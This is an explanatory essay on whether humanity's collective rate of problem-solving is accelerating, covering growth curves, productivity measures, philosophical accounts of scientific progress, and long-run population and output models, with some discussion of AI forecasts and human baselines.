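# How fast humanity solves problems, and which humans to compare AI with

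## The two questions and the ideas they need

The rate of collective problem-solving is how much a whole society solves per unit of time, given a stated way of counting and weighing problems. Economists and others have tried to establish whether this rate is rising for humanity as a whole. A related question is which humans to use as the benchmark when judging humanity's progress or comparing it with the progress of artificial intelligence (AI).

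Both questions underlie a familiar forecast that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would enable biology and medicine to make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have achieved over the next 50 to 100. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued for a wider version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), covering technology and intellectual life in general. Amodei has since widened his forecast to scientific and economic progress, according to Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?* (2026).

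The forecast, as people usually repeat it, leaves two things undefined. One is the unit of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century of progress by listing developments from 1925 to 2025, including quantum theory, penicillin, the digital computer, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, universal human rights and existentialism. Nobody has a common unit for these. For their calculations, they switch to an economic index of technology, which reflects advances like penicillin far better than advances like Gödel's theorems. They also hold that a century's worth of development could happen without any progress in medicine if fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. That is correct for an average across fields, but someone who cares mainly about disease would not call it a century of progress.

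The other undefined part is what people would have achieved over the same period without AI. We can only estimate this no-AI counterfactual, because nobody can observe it. For biology, Amodei suggests looking at what the field achieved in the twentieth century, extrapolating from the first two decades of the twenty-first, or imagining ten more advances like CRISPR (a technique for editing genes) and fifty more like CAR-T (a cancer treatment that uses modified immune cells). The first two methods give the same answer only if biology progressed at the same pace in both centuries. Estimating a century of human progress therefore requires knowing whether progress has been speeding up or slowing down.

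### Stock, rate and acceleration

The stock of solved problems is everything people have solved so far. The rate is how much they add to the stock per unit of time, and acceleration is a rise in the rate over time. The three are related like a car's distance, speed and acceleration. Unless knowledge gets lost, the stock grows every year, even when the rate is falling, so a long list of recent achievements is not evidence of acceleration.

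Steady progress is common. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 points a year on a standard rating scale since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. That figure comes from *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR plotted cumulative discoveries over time in several fields and looked for changes in slope, since a steepening slope means that discovery is accelerating. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in the improvement of algorithms.

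A rate can be expressed in more than one way, and the choice can reverse the answer. An absolute rate is the number of units per year. A proportional rate is the percentage of the existing stock per year. A per-person rate divides the year's solutions by the number of people who worked on them. The following figures are invented.

| Year | Stock at start of year | Problems solved in the year | Growth of the stock | Researchers | Solutions per 100 researchers |
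|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 500 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 105 | 9.5% | 600 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 1,205 | 110 | 9.1% | 700 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 1,315 | 115 | 8.7% | 800 | 14.4 |

This society's problem-solving is accelerating in absolute terms, since its members solve five more problems each year than the year before. In proportional terms it is slowing down, from 10 per cent a year to 8.7. Each researcher's output also falls by more than a quarter over the four years.

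The figures in the table are consistent with one another, and the same arithmetic applies generally. The proportional rate falls whenever the yearly number of solutions grows by a smaller percentage than the stock does. In year 2 the solutions grew by 5 per cent, while the stock had just grown by 10 per cent. Solutions per researcher fall whenever the workforce grows by a larger percentage than the solutions do, and here it grew by 20 per cent. A society can therefore keep increasing its yearly number of solutions for a long time by hiring more researchers, even as each researcher finds the work harder. Someone waiting for a cure has reason to care about solutions per year, but a government deciding how many scientists to pay for also needs to know solutions per researcher.

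Totals can also mislead because they mix parts that grow at different speeds. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. This is a steep proportional acceleration, but Todd attributes it mostly to a change of mix. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. That shift can make the total accelerate even if neither company does. The same thing can happen to humanity's problem-solving if a fast-moving field comes to make up more of the count.

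### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Three patterns of growth recur in this subject. They are easiest to tell apart by their doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so the absolute rate is constant but the proportional rate falls towards zero. A stock of 100 that gains 10 a year doubles in 10 years, but the next doubling takes 20 years and the one after that takes 40.

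Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially since 1900. According to a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, it grows at about 3 per cent a year, so it doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30 per cent a year, which the report calls explosive growth, it would double every two to three years. The absolute rate of exponential growth keeps rising while the proportional rate stays the same, so two people who disagree about whether an exponential curve is accelerating can both be right if they mean different rates.

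Under hyperbolic growth, the proportional growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the simplest case, the quantity equals a constant divided by the time left until some fixed date, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Starting 200 years before the date, the first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, and the third 25. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 200 years, so the curve reaches infinity at the fixed date. A hyperbola may fit the past well, but no real quantity can become infinite, so something must break the pattern before that date.

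Hyperbolic growth needs a feedback loop in which people use output to pay for more research and machines, which raise output further. In a model analyzed in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), growth is exponential at one exact strength of the combined feedback and hyperbolic at any greater strength. Exponential growth is therefore a boundary case in this model, even though it looks like the natural default on a chart.

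Charts often plot growing quantities on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples and exponential growth is a straight line. Whether a straight line counts as "no acceleration" then depends on whether the reader has absolute or proportional rates in mind. For example, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability. One measure was the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and the paper fitted the curves to the logarithm of that length. A finding of acceleration on this measure therefore means that the doubling time has shortened, which is a much stronger result than a finding of larger absolute gains.

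Epoch AI found it there and on two of the other measures, but not on the fourth, an index built from unusual programming tasks. Epoch AI could not determine the shape of the growth, because several upward-bending curves predicted held-out data about equally well. A few years of data are rarely enough to separate exponential from hyperbolic growth, since the two look alike until the hyperbola nears the date at which it goes to infinity.

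### World output and productivity as substitutes for a count

No one keeps a register of all the problems that humanity has solved, so economists work with substitutes.

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. It rises when people find better methods, but also when more people work with the old ones.

Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual economic proxy for technology, is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they estimate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output.

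*Backward Growth Accounting* (2025) gives an example in which output grows by 5 per cent. Additional labour accounts for 0.67 percentage points of this and additional capital for 1.98. The remaining 2.35 points, or 47 per cent of the growth, are growth in total factor productivity (TFP). This remainder is an imperfect measure of problem-solving because it includes the economist's measurement errors and leaves out any theorem that no one has yet used in production.

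TFP also gives a real example of the disagreement in the invented table. Growth theory usually assumes that TFP grows exponentially, with each year's expected gain proportional to its current level. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found instead that it grows linearly, by roughly equal amounts, and that these amounts changed only in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the two models on American data. They gave the additive model a low prior probability, but the evidence still strongly favoured it. If they are right, a falling percentage growth rate of TFP does not show that innovators are adding less each year, because equal gains are a shrinking percentage of a rising total.

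How much progress a century represents depends on whether growth compounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century of progress by growth in total factor productivity (TFP) of 1.25 per cent a year. Compounded over a hundred years, that multiplies TFP by about 3.5. If TFP instead rises each year by 1.25 per cent of today's level, it multiplies by only 2.25. Growth starts at the same rate in both cases, but an AI-driven decade could match the second total and still fall well short of the first.

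### Baselines and reference groups

A human baseline is the human performance or rate of progress with which something else is compared. The reference group is the people whose performance sets that baseline. "Better than humans" has no definite meaning until someone names the reference group. A model may outscore the average adult but do worse than a specialist, or outscore every individual specialist but do worse than a large laboratory.

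Labels for reference groups are often less precise than they sound. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that leading AI models outscore "Ph.D-level experts" on a test of hard science questions. They explain in a footnote that the phrase covers both people who have completed a doctoral programme in biology, physics or chemistry and people still enrolled in one. They use a different standard for artificial general intelligence, which requires performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A model that meets one of these standards may not meet the other.

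Both of those baselines are levels, which are fixed marks, such as a test score, that a model either reaches or does not. A baseline can also be a rate, such as progress per year, and then the comparison is between speeds. Amodei's 50 to 100 years of biology is a rate baseline, and so is the one in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR examined the company's internal data. According to the passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR described this as about two years of historical progress in one.

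The reference group is Anthropic's staff in earlier years, with whatever tools they had. That makes the baseline easy to measure, but the past rate may differ from what the rate would be now without AI, since a company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more computers. METR therefore had to investigate the cause separately. It ruled out faster growth in training computation and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check little of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

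An AI model can surpass a given level of human performance without changing how fast humanity solves problems. For example, it might beat every biologist on an exam in a year when biology advanced no faster than before. Test questions are short and self-contained, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. Amodei expects such delays to persist even with very capable AI, so he doubts that a hundred years of progress in biology could happen in one year.

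### Who asks

Several groups study these questions, mostly separately. Growth economists study what raises output per person and whether new ideas will keep raising it, and they measure TFP. Researchers who study science ask whether discovery has become slower or more expensive, and they count papers, patents and researchers. AI evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI need human baselines to interpret test scores, and past rates to notice a speed-up early enough to act on it. Forecasters such as Todd look for the same speed-up in revenue and other market data. Two groups can reach opposite verdicts on the same period without either making a mistake. In *A golden age of science is coming* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith already sees signs that AI is speeding up science, but says it is far too early to tell how much AI will raise TFP growth.

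## What counts as one problem, and how much it weighs

Output and productivity measure problem-solving only indirectly. To count solved problems directly, we need rules for telling one problem from several, deciding when a problem is solved, weighting problems by importance or difficulty, and handling problems that people drop or replace. Different rules can make problem-solving over the same period look faster or slower.

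### Hard cases for each rule

If mathematicians prove a conjecture using twenty lemmas, the smaller results on which the proof rests, they have solved one problem or twenty, depending on the unit. For judging acceleration, the choice of unit matters less than keeping it consistent. If every proof has twenty lemmas, counting lemmas instead of conjectures multiplies each year's total by twenty and leaves the percentage growth unchanged. But counting lemmas is misleading if the number per proof changes. If mathematicians prove ten conjectures a year, but use five lemmas per proof in one decade and twenty in a later one, the count rises from 50 lemmas a year to 200. One workable rule is to count only statements that someone had posed before they were proved. This excludes most lemmas, but also any discovery that nobody had thought to ask about.

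A yes-or-no rule for whether a problem is solved works poorly for diseases that doctors can treat but not cure. Insulin has kept people with type 1 diabetes alive since the 1920s, but they still have the disease. A rule that counts only cures gives insulin no credit, while one that counts survival treats the problem as solved in the 1920s and gives no credit for a century of better treatment. Partial credit avoids both results, but someone has to decide how much each advance gets. The other option is to split the disease into separate problems of survival, complications and cure, which again raises the question of what counts as one problem.

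Problems can be weighted by importance or by difficulty, and the two often differ. A vaccine that was cheap to develop may save millions of lives, while a theorem that took a century to prove may matter only to specialists. Measuring difficulty by the work that went into a solution would make difficulty-weighted output per hour of work constant by definition, so nobody could ever find that research had become harder.

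Researchers drop some questions without answering them. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (Koertge, 1981) points out that the oxygen theory cannot answer questions about phlogiston and can only reject their assumption that phlogiston exists. The chemists learned something by dropping those questions, so they seem to deserve some credit. But if we count every dropped question as solved, the total will rise whenever researchers give up on one.

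Counting dropped questions as solved can also count the same question twice, once when it is dropped and again when it is answered. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Thinking about Progress*, give the example of gravity acting at a distance. Physicists before Newton considered this an important problem, Newton's successors dismissed it, and Einstein later answered it with the curvature of space-time. It is safest to report dropped questions separately, so that readers can see how much of a rise comes from them.

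### Laudan's way of keeping score

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan offered a detailed scheme for counting and weighing problems in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He held that science aims to solve problems, and that it progresses when its theories get better at solving them, whether or not the theories are true.

*Scientific Rationality and Progress* (Moser, 1991) summarizes a book by Laudan that divides problems into empirical and conceptual ones. For Laudan, an empirical problem is a question about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall to earth with regularity. The supposed fact behind it need not be real, as long as scientists believe in it and think it needs explaining. An unsolved empirical problem doesn't count against any theory until one theory solves it, and then it becomes an anomaly for every theory that hasn't.

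A conceptual problem is a defect in a theory itself. The theory may be vague or inconsistent, or it may conflict with another theory that scientists have good reason to hold. It may even be defective because it is merely compatible with another theory that it ought to support.

Laudan's guidelines for weighting give more importance to a solved problem if a rival theory has already solved it, if it had been an anomaly for some theory, or if it concerns basic processes to which others reduce. A general problem also outweighs a narrower one if any solution to the first also solves the second. Anomalies weigh more the further the prediction misses the measurement and the longer they have resisted solution. The score is then:

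effectiveness = weighted empirical problems solved − weighted anomalies − weighted conceptual problems

Suppose every weight is one, and a theory has 12 solutions, 3 anomalies and 2 conceptual problems. It scores 7. A successor with 11 solutions, 1 anomaly and no conceptual problems scores 10. Replacing the first theory with the second is progress, even though the second has one fewer solution.

Laudan applies the score mainly to research traditions, families of theories that share assumptions about what exists and how to study it. A tradition's general progress is the gain from its oldest theories to its newest, while its rate of progress is the change over a chosen period. A young tradition can therefore have a high rate but little general progress. Laudan held that it is always rational to work on a tradition with a higher rate than its rivals, even when the evidence does not yet justify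 accepting it.

Koertge mainly objects to the standard for a solution. In her example, a madhouse inmate wonders why he is Napoleon. Another inmate offers a theory that implies he is, and both are delighted. By their own standards, they have solved a problem and made progress.

Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, replied that standards change over time without all being equally good, and that scientists should use the best available. He also defended leaving truth out of his definition of solving a problem. Under that definition, a theory solves a problem if the theory and the starting conditions together entail a description of the state of affairs in question. Ptolemy's astronomy did this for the apparent backward motion of the planets, although it was false. Laudan argued that if only good theories could solve problems, nobody could use solved problems to find out which theories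 are good.

Moser found that Laudan's account is circular. Laudan defines rational choices as those that increase problem-solving effectiveness, but he needs standards of rationality to say which solutions are adequate. This threatens his theory of rationality more than a count of solved problems, because someone who only wants to measure a rate can choose one standard of adequacy and apply it to every period.

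The lack of a unit is more serious for that purpose. Koertge objected that every theory solves infinitely many problems, since it has infinitely many consequences. Laudan answered that only states of affairs people have already observed count, and these are finite. He was right, but this doesn't define the unit, because a thousand recorded positions of Mars could be a thousand problems or one. He conceded in the same reply that his account still lacked clear criteria for what counts as one problem and how much each should weigh.

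The weights can also change which theory looks better. According to *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993), chemists between 1840 and 1885 preferred Liebig's theory of acids, which had three major conceptual problems, to Lavoisier's, which had one. A defender of Laudan's model could reply that Lavoisier's one problem outweighed Liebig's three. But that reply would fit any choice the chemists made, unless the defender can set the weights without looking at what they chose.

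### Knowledge, closeness to truth and understanding

The philosopher Alexander Bird instead holds that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, so a new claim counts only if it is true, believed and justified by evidence. When scientists replace one false theory with a better false one, Bird credits them with the true consequences of the new theory that they now know.

Ilkka Niiniluoto measures progress by truthlikeness, which depends on both how accurate and how informative a theory is. "The Earth is a sphere" is strictly false, but it is more truthlike than the true statement that the Earth is not flat, because it is much more informative. Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* defines C* as the complete true description of the world in some chosen language, and Tr(T, C*) as a number between 0 and 1 for how well theory T matches C*. Replacing T with T′ is progress if Tr(T′, C*) is greater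 than Tr(T, C*).

Nobody has C*, so scientists can only estimate the score. They do this by averaging over the possible complete descriptions Cᵢ, each weighted by its probability given the evidence E:

expected truthlikeness of T = Σ Pr(Cᵢ | E) × Tr(T, Cᵢ)

David Miller pressed the standing objection that translating two theories into another language can reverse their ranking. The same step would then count as progress in one language and decline in another.

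Finnur Dellsén proposes that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world than before. They do not need to justify the explanation, or even believe it.

Under these views, Einstein's work on Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, counts as progress at different times. *Einsteins random walk* (2005) explains that because the grains never seemed to stop, it looked possible to extract endless work from them, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. In 1905 Einstein explained the motion by collisions with molecules. He relied on the kinetic theory of heat, which was still highly speculative, and Jean Perrin confirmed his predictions only in 1908, according to a University of Rhode Island outline. Dellsén counts the explanation as progress in 1905, while Bird's criterion counts it only once the evidence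 was in.

Two more cases from the same debate produce a wider range of verdicts. In the first, the medieval scholar Nicole d'Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and might have adopted a theory to explain why. The second is a real but meaningless correlation between births outside Berlin's hospitals and the number of storks around the city. The table applies each definition to all three cases.

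| What counts as progress | Einstein's explanation | A theory of goat's blood and diamonds | The stork correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (Laudan) | Yes, in 1905 | Yes, for those who believe in the effect | No, since it solves nothing |
| Truthlikeness (Niiniluoto) | Yes, once physicists accepted it | No | Yes |
| Knowledge (Bird) | Yes, once the evidence justified it | No | Yes |
| Understanding (Dellsén) | Yes, in 1905 | No | No |

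The disagreement about Einstein hardly affects a rate measured over a century, because it changes the date of one success by about three years. The disagreement about the storks matters more, because scientists who collected facts in bulk without explaining them could speed up greatly by Bird's standard and not at all by Dellsén's.

### Philosophy, where experts do not agree on the solutions

All these schemes are easiest to apply when experts agree about what they have solved, and philosophers mostly do not. David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), accepts that philosophy makes some progress. He measures progress by how far a field collectively converges on the truth, and compares philosophy with mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

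A field's big questions are those its members consider big at a given time. Convergence is the increase in agreement on an answer between the start and end of a period, and Chalmers measures it on the questions that were big at the start. Using today's big questions would bias the result, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big. He suggests measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. He calls convergence "large" if it matches that of the hard sciences over the same period.

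The argument has two premises:

1. There has not been large collective convergence on the big questions of philosophy.
2. If there has not been large collective convergence on them, there has not been large collective convergence to the truth on them.

It follows that philosophers have not converged to the truth on these questions to the degree that scientists have on theirs.

Chalmers supports the first premise with a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly English-speaking and analytic. About 47 per cent of some 2,000 recipients answered. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular view had less than 60 per cent support, and only one view, that the external world is real and knowable, had more than 80 per cent. The survey measures agreement in a single year, so by itself it can't show whether philosophers have converged over time. Chalmers says a proper test would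 need similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, and from other fields.

Chalmers's evidence about change comes from comparing two lists of problems. When he wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900 and partly solved seven. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) had led to universal agreement. The lists are not equivalent samples, because Hilbert was choosing targets for mathematicians and Russell was introducing beginners to philosophy.

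The second premise could be false, even though it looks like a matter of logic. If scientists had converged on errors while philosophers moved closer to the truth, philosophy could match science on truth despite having less agreement. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, especially if each question has a few broad answers, since a theory can be wrong in detail and still fall under the right broad answer.

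Dellsén and colleagues report several philosophers' objections to the argument. Daniel Stoljar argues that people confuse old problems with their successors. He thinks philosophers have solved Descartes's mind-body problem and now work on a different problem with the same name. Counting these as two problems instead of one changes the number solved from zero to one. Bryan Frances argues that philosophers agree more than they seem to, because they debate their disagreements and don't mention what they agree on.

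Herman Cappelen denies that progress requires agreement. If one member of a search party finds a gold coin in a haystack, the party has found it. Dellsén and colleagues disagree because they think progress belongs to the community, and one philosopher may gain knowledge while others lose it. They add that disagreement threatens progress mainly on views like Bird's, on which progress requires justification. If progress doesn't require justification, a community could make progress by moving closer to the truth, even if its members couldn't prove it to one another.

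Chalmers guesses that, if the convergence so far was towards the truth, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809. Read as percentage points, that is half a point to one point per decade. Philosophers have also refuted many specific theories, and the profession's output has grown over the long term, so counting either of those would suggest much faster progress. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) argues that growing output with little convergence is a reason to worry that academic philosophy is somewhat absurd. At the least, this combination means that we can't use the number of publications to measure how many questions have been settled.

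### Selection

A popular explanation for philosophy's poor record is that its successful parts become separate fields. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy as people found precise methods for their questions, so the questions still called philosophy are the ones nobody can yet settle. Chalmers accepts part of this, but objects that psychology has done little to settle the mind-body problem, and that we still need to explain why these particular questions remain.

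Selection affects other fields too, because people tend to solve the easy problems first. A team that faced problems needing one year of work, two years, three years and so on, and took them in that order, would solve ten in its first 55 years and only four in the next 55, even if its members stayed equally able. A count may therefore fall because the remaining problems are harder, or stay steady because growing ability or effort offsets the difficulty. Economists try to separate these factors using research spending and the growth of technology, as discussed later.

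New problems also arise, often because someone has solved an old one. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, searched 34 million papers from 1900 to 2020 for gaps in knowledge that new research had opened. They built a network by linking concepts that appeared in the same paper, and recorded a gap whenever a new link completed a ring of concepts with no links across it. Leonard Adleman opened one in 1994 with a paper that used DNA molecules to solve a route-finding puzzle. Another team closed it just over two years later by using DNA to simulate logic circuits.

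Only 0.84 per cent of papers opened a gap in the network of concepts. That share grew until about 1930 and then declined steadily, but the number of papers grew enormously, so the number of gaps opened may not have fallen. Such a gap is also not the same as a problem that someone wants solved. Still, the work shows why the number of open problems is a poor measure of progress, because a field can solve many problems and end up with more than it had.

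A list of problems also reflects its author's judgement. The success rate will be higher if the author includes only questions that look solvable within twenty years than if they favor ancient mysteries. Kedrick and colleagues note that physical scientists tend to share lists of unsolved problems, while social scientists agree less about which questions most need answers. The same percentage of solved problems can therefore mean different things in physics and sociology.

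### A single rate for a whole society

Robert Shour (2009), in *A theory of intelligence*, tried to sidestep most of these difficulties by proposing that a society has one general rate of problem-solving, which applies to language, science, music, sport and daily life alike. It is an outlying proposal, far from the usual methods of economists and philosophers of science. If N(t₁) and N(t₂) are the numbers of solved problems at two dates, the average rate r is:

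r = ln[N(t₂) / N(t₁)] ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

The formula needs only the ratio of the two numbers, so Shour looks for quantities that might grow at the same rate as N. He uses average IQ scores, the size of the English vocabulary and the efficiency of lighting, and treats their similar growth rates as evidence of a single underlying rate. One of his calculations uses 3.41 per cent per decade. At that rate the stock of solved problems would double in about 200 years, far more slowly than the world economy does.

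Shour's proposal assumes that new words and better lamps both represent solved problems, in proportions that stay fixed for centuries. He also assumes that problems of every kind take the same amount of energy to solve on average, which is close to weighting problems by effort. He explicitly leaves aside what counts as a single solved problem. Three series with similar growth rates are weak support for such strong assumptions, since quantities can grow at similar rates for unrelated reasons.

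Even if the assumptions held, the formula could not show acceleration from two dates alone. It gives the average proportional rate between them, which is the same whether the rate rose, fell or stayed constant.

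## Ten thousand years of growth as evidence of acceleration

The longest series for testing whether growth has accelerated cover world population and gross world product (GWP). Scholars have extended them back to 10,000 BCE and, more speculatively, to a million BCE. On these figures, early doublings took thousands of years, while world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Some economists attribute the speed-up to a feedback loop between people and ideas. If they are right, growth normally accelerates as a larger society solves more problems, and the steady growth of the last two centuries needs explaining.

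### People produce ideas, and ideas support more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the argument from four premises:

1. Each person has some chance of inventing something useful, and this chance does not depend on how many other people there are.
2. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others.
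3. Better technology lets the same land feed more people.
4. Population grows until income per person is back at subsistence.

A larger population therefore invents more, and its inventions support still more people, so population grows faster as it gets larger.

With land fixed, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less. Income per person is then A × p^(α − 1), which stays at subsistence only if population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. By the first two premises, technology grows at a rate of q × p, where q is the research productivity of one person. Population therefore grows at a rate of q × p/(1 − α), so doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

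Population growth can accelerate even if inventing gets harder as technology advances. Kremer considered a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate of population is then proportional to p^α, where p is population and α is roughly 2/3, so it still rises with population. The finding that total factor productivity (TFP) grows linearly is therefore compatible with acceleration, because technology that grows linearly with a constant number of inventors can accelerate if inventions increase that number.

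*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) illustrates the loop with output in place of population. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. Every input triples, and output rises ninefold to 36. By the same arithmetic, output rises 49-fold in the third generation. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled each time.

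Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this result because technology in it improves at a constant rate that nothing else in the model affects. Economists who use it therefore assume steady growth rather than derive it.

### The growth equation

Most of this literature uses some version of one equation:

g = s × y^B

Here y is population or output, g is its proportional growth rate, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's basic model. If B is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up less sharply. At B = 0.55, for example, doubling the size of the economy raises its growth rate by 46 per cent.

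The equation is easy to solve by following y^(−B) instead of y. When B is above 0, this quantity falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. If y starts at y₀, then after t years:

y = [y₀^(−B) − s × B × t]^(−1/B)

The bracket reaches zero after 1/(B × g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate, and y is then infinite. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 1,000 years.

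| Doubling | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Second | 1,000 | 683 | 500 |
| Third | 1,000 | 467 | 250 |
| Fourth | 1,000 | 319 | 125 |
| Time until y is infinite | Never | About 3,150 years | 2,000 years |

Any B above 0 leads to infinity, so the difference between 0.55 and 1 affects only how soon the curve gets there.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

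In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding makes most animals compete, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. They estimated B at about 1.01, and the curve typically missed the data by about 7 per cent. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years.

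That date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The formula gives about 205 billion for the start of 2026. Its margin of error does not explain the gap, since even a doomsday in 2032 would imply around 30 billion people today.

The forecast did well at first. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. But the formula required the growth rate to keep rising, and the rate had already peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Although the formula closely fit two thousand years of data, it gave almost no warning of this change, which came within a decade of the forecast. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that slower population growth broke the feedback loop, because societies stopped turning their extra output into extra people who could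 do research.

### Kremer's two tests

Kremer first checked whether population had grown faster when it was larger, using 37 growth rates from a million BCE to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 per cent from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, by 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600, and by about 2 per cent in the 1960s. Kremer estimated B at 1.03 for the whole period and 1.22 without the last two observations, but warned that a wide range of values fitted almost as well.

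Anything that made growth speed up over time could have produced this pattern, not only a rising population. Kremer's second test is better at isolating the effect of population. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones would have had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

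The table compares the regions around 1500, when contact resumed. For the last column, Kremer chose the model's research productivity to match the Old World and then calculated the density of the other regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
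| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | not calculated |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars but lagged behind the Old World. Mainland Australians had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmanians lacked. Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

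This is good evidence that isolation holds back small populations, but weaker evidence for the equation. Five regions is a small sample, and a large landmass also has more species to domesticate and more varied climates. The model gets the Americas wrong by a factor of six. The test also compares regions, so it cannot show how smoothly growth accelerated in any of them.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

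In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson modeled world output since two million BCE as the sum of four exponential curves, each growing at its own constant rate, rather than as a single accelerating curve. A part that starts tiny but grows faster than the others eventually outgrows them, and the growth rate of the whole economy then rises toward that part's rate.

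| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The four modes fit the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison makes the modes look better than they should, because they have eight adjustable numbers (four starting sizes and four growth rates), while a hyperbola has at most three. An error of 1.8 per cent is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the early data, so some of the close fit must come from matching other people's guesses.

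Hanson could not easily interpret the 58-year mode, which seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He preferred a version with three modes and an adjustable transition, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The switch is very gradual when a is near 0 and becomes more abrupt as a grows. He estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, which fits the idea that farmers displaced hunters while industry and farming helped each other.

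In this version, industry doubles every 6.3 years and overtakes farming in 2020. At that point the economy's growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, or a doubling every 12.5 years. World output actually took 19 years to double before 2019, so Hanson's preferred model also predicted growth that was too fast.

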